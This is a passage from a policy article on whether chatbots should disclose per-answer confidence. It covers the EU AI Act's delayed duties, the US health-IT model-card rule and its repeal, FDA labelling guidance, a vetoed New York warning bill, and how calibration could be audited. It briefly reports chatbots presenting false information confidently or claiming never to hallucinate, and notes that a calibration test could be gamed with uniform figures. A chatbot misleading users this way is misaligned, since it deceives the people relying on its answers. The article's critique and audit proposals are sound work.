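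A provider could meet part of this duty by showing a confidence figure beside each application, but the article doesn't mention such figures and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider could instead offer explanations, training or a second review. There is some evidence for choosing these, because several displays in the experiments on users didn't improve decisions. Automation bias also has causes besides the display, including some the provider can't control. For example, staff may accept whatever the software recommends if their employer gives them only 30 seconds per application.

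These duties haven't started yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI kept its original date, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

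A general chatbot normally falls outside the high-risk category, even when people ask it about medicine or law. If an employer used one to rank job applicants, that use could fall under the high-risk rules. The Act separately requires companies that make general-purpose models to provide documentation to regulators and to businesses that build on the models, but these duties don't cover confidence figures for users.

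### US rules for health records

In the United States, the most detailed disclosure rule covers software for patients' health records, which the federal health department certifies through its office ONC. Certified developers serve over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*. ONC adopted the rule even though Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft.

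Since January 2025, software that comes with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to provide 31 pieces of information about it (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). This information, often called a model card, covers who built and funded the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known limits and its test results. Chatbots were probably covered too if a developer supplied them with certified software to support medical decisions (Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

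The rule's text, *Decision support interventions* (2024), requires developers to report the tool's validity and fairness on data from the same source as its training data, on data from elsewhere, and on the hospital's own data. But developers could state that the information wasn't available for the last two, so a company could comply by reporting results only for the first.

A developer's own test results can greatly overstate how well a model will work at a particular hospital. Epic had reported that its sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it 76–83% of the time. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients in 2021, the figure was 63%.

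The rule also limited who had to get the information. The software had to make it available to "a limited set of identified users", so a nurse responding to an alert might never see it. The rule also didn't require any information about confidence in a particular alert. A sepsis score is often already a probability, but a nurse who sees "30% risk" still can't tell whether that estimate is based on many similar patients or hardly any.

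ONC's final rule, from October 26, 2026, removes both the model cards and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC first proposed cutting 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, but the final rule cuts only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and a few parts take effect on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). So the requirements remain formally in force until at least December 27.

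When ONC proposed HTI-5, it argued that nobody had demonstrated the clinical usefulness of model cards, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports claimed savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, which doesn't show what the model cards cost.

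The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI tools that count as medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends labels that describe a device's performance and limitations. The FDA usually wants test results to include confidence intervals. For example, if a device found 90 of 100 tumours in a test, the 95% interval would run from about 83% to 94%. This range reflects how precisely the test measured the device's performance, not how uncertain the device's result is for one patient's scan.

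FDA guidance isn't legally binding, so it can't require a company to show how confident its product is for each patient. A chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical purposes usually isn't a medical device.

### Has anyone proposed confidence for each answer?

State legislators have mostly worked on other chatbot problems. Three weeks before the veto, Hochul signed a law against "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California passed a law in September that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (JCOTS, 2026), from a Virginia legislative commission, reviewed state laws and proposals in Congress but concentrated on emotional harm, companionship and children. No bill requiring chatbots to show a confidence level with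 each answer appears to have reached a vote in any state.

Campaigners have also described the problem without proposing a duty to disclose uncertainty. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), which lists 37 manipulative or deceptive designs. One is "Hallucinations", false information that a chatbot presents with confidence. Another, "Misrepresenting", includes chatbots that claim never to hallucinate.

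CDT's list covers harmful designs whether or not the company intended them. That approach fits missing uncertainty displays well, because a chatbot can mislead people by sounding sure even if nobody decided to hide its uncertainty. But the recommendations deal with privacy, autonomy, emotional manipulation and money, and none includes a confidence display. The closest one is for companies to measure and publish how often their models flatter users. A similar measure for calibration would give a figure for the whole system, not for each answer.

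The term "dark pattern" also has a narrower meaning in law. Joshi and colleagues explain that legal definitions focus on practices that get people to hand over money, data or something else of value. A regulator might struggle to apply those definitions to a confident but wrong answer about history, especially one from a free chatbot.

Santa Clara University's *Certainly, here is a blog post* argues more bluntly that chatbots sound certain but shouldn't, whatever the subject. It cites a 2019 magazine article about giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty to make them more ethical. This is an argument about good design, which legislators would still have to turn into a rule.

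The most obvious rule, requiring companies to disclose whatever confidence figures they have, would penalize only companies that measure confidence, much as the risk of lawsuits already does. A workable rule would also have to require the measurement, define which statements count as claims, and specify how doubtful a claim must be before the company has to mark it for the user.

### One answer on the screen

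Suppose a user asks a chatbot about labetalol, the blood-pressure drug from Warren's experiment. The chatbot answers that the drug blocks some effects of adrenaline, that adults usually start on 500 mg twice a day, and that nobody should stop taking it suddenly. The first and last claims are right, but the dose is five times too high.

Under New York's bill, the user would see all three sentences in plain text, with nothing to distinguish the dose from the other two claims. A notice such as "AI-generated answers may be inaccurate" would appear somewhere conspicuous on the screen, though the bill didn't specify the exact wording.

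For comparison, an invented per-answer rule might require chatbots to mark any factual claim with less than a 70% estimated chance of being right.

| Rule | What the user would see with the answer |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | "You are chatting with an AI" |
| New York bill | "AI-generated answers may be inaccurate" |
| EU accuracy rules, if they applied | Nothing, because the figures go to the deployer |
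| Invented per-answer rule, low estimate for the dose | "500 mg twice a day" in colour, with "Low confidence: check the package or ask a pharmacist" |
| Invented per-answer rule, high estimate for the dose | Plain text |

The last row could happen because comparing repeated answers can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The chatbot would then comply with the invented rule while giving a dangerous answer with no mark on it. It would be safer to also require a general warning, so that users don't assume unmarked answers are correct.

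### Objections and replies

ONC objected that nobody has shown model cards help, and the same objection could apply to any required label. It has some force, because few of the tested displays clearly improved people's decisions. But ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, less than a year after developers had to start providing the cards, which left little time to collect evidence. The cards also went to only a few people at each hospital, so even a useful card might have had no visible effect on patients. Legislators who share ONC's concern could require a trial before a permanent rule. Chatbot companies could easily run one, since they already test other changes on some of their users.

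A second complaint is that people stop noticing warnings they see all the time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, makes this argument in its *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026), comparing AI warnings with cookie notices and the alarms that nurses learn to ignore. CCIA quotes the bill's earlier wording, including "consistently apprise", and fears that voice assistants would have to read out a warning before every response. The final text had dropped that phrase, which makes the voice assistant example less convincing, but the point about repetition still holds.

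However, the fatigue argument is stronger against general warnings than against flags on doubtful answers. In the break-even example, 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong. A general warning would appear on all 1,000, and 90% of those answers would be right. Flags appeared on 195 answers, of which 69% were right. If only 20 answers were wrong, those shares would be 98% for the general warning and 92% for the flags. Flags would also interrupt people far less often. They could still wear users out, but concern about fatigue is a reason to prefer them to a warning on every answer.

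CCIA objects on free-speech grounds, arguing that courts have allowed mandatory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. The Supreme Court's test for advertising, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), is less strict and allows the government to require factual and uncontroversial information if the burden is reasonable. A warning that AI output may be inaccurate is uncontroversial, and companies already print one themselves.

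A confidence figure is much easier to dispute. In the example of a three-token word, the same probabilities gave 36% or 74% uncertainty depending on how the designer combined them. A company could complain that the state was forcing it to publish a number it didn't believe. A rule that let companies choose their method and then tested the results would be easier to defend. Hochul's worry about art and fiction is simpler to address, because a rule about factual claims could exempt creative work.

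If companies could choose their own method, outsiders could still check the figures by collecting answers labelled 90% and counting how many are right. This doesn't require the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can't recompute for a closed model. With 400 answers, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Testing 20 subjects separately would take 8,000 answers. If a qualified person needed six minutes to check each one and was paid $50 an hour, the audit would cost $40,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI or Google.

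Auditors would also have to check that right answers get higher confidence figures than wrong ones, since a company could pass a calibration test by putting its average accuracy on every answer. They would need to use questions the company hadn't seen. California's new child-safety law shows that a state can require independent audits of chatbots, though auditing confidence figures would need different expertise.

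The cost would matter far more to a small firm. NetChoice, another trade group, warns in its *Testimony in Opposition to Connecticut SB 5* that different rules in every state make compliance hard for small businesses. That bill concerned companion chatbots, but the argument applies here too. A fixed notice costs almost nothing to add, so New York's bill threatened small firms mainly through its penalties. A tutoring service with 2,000 users that forgot the notice could have owed up to $2 million. A cap on fines, or 30 days to correct a mistake, would remove most of that risk.

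Such a firm would find it harder to show a confidence level for each answer, because it usually rents a model through an API that may not return probabilities. Without them, it would have to pay to generate each answer several times or to have a second model check it. Legislators could require the company that runs the model, which can compute the figures most cheaply, to supply them. The tutoring service would then only have to display them. Under such a rule, OpenAI and Google would have to start giving developers a confidence measure for their newest reasoning models, though it wouldn't have to be the token probabilities they have withdrawn.
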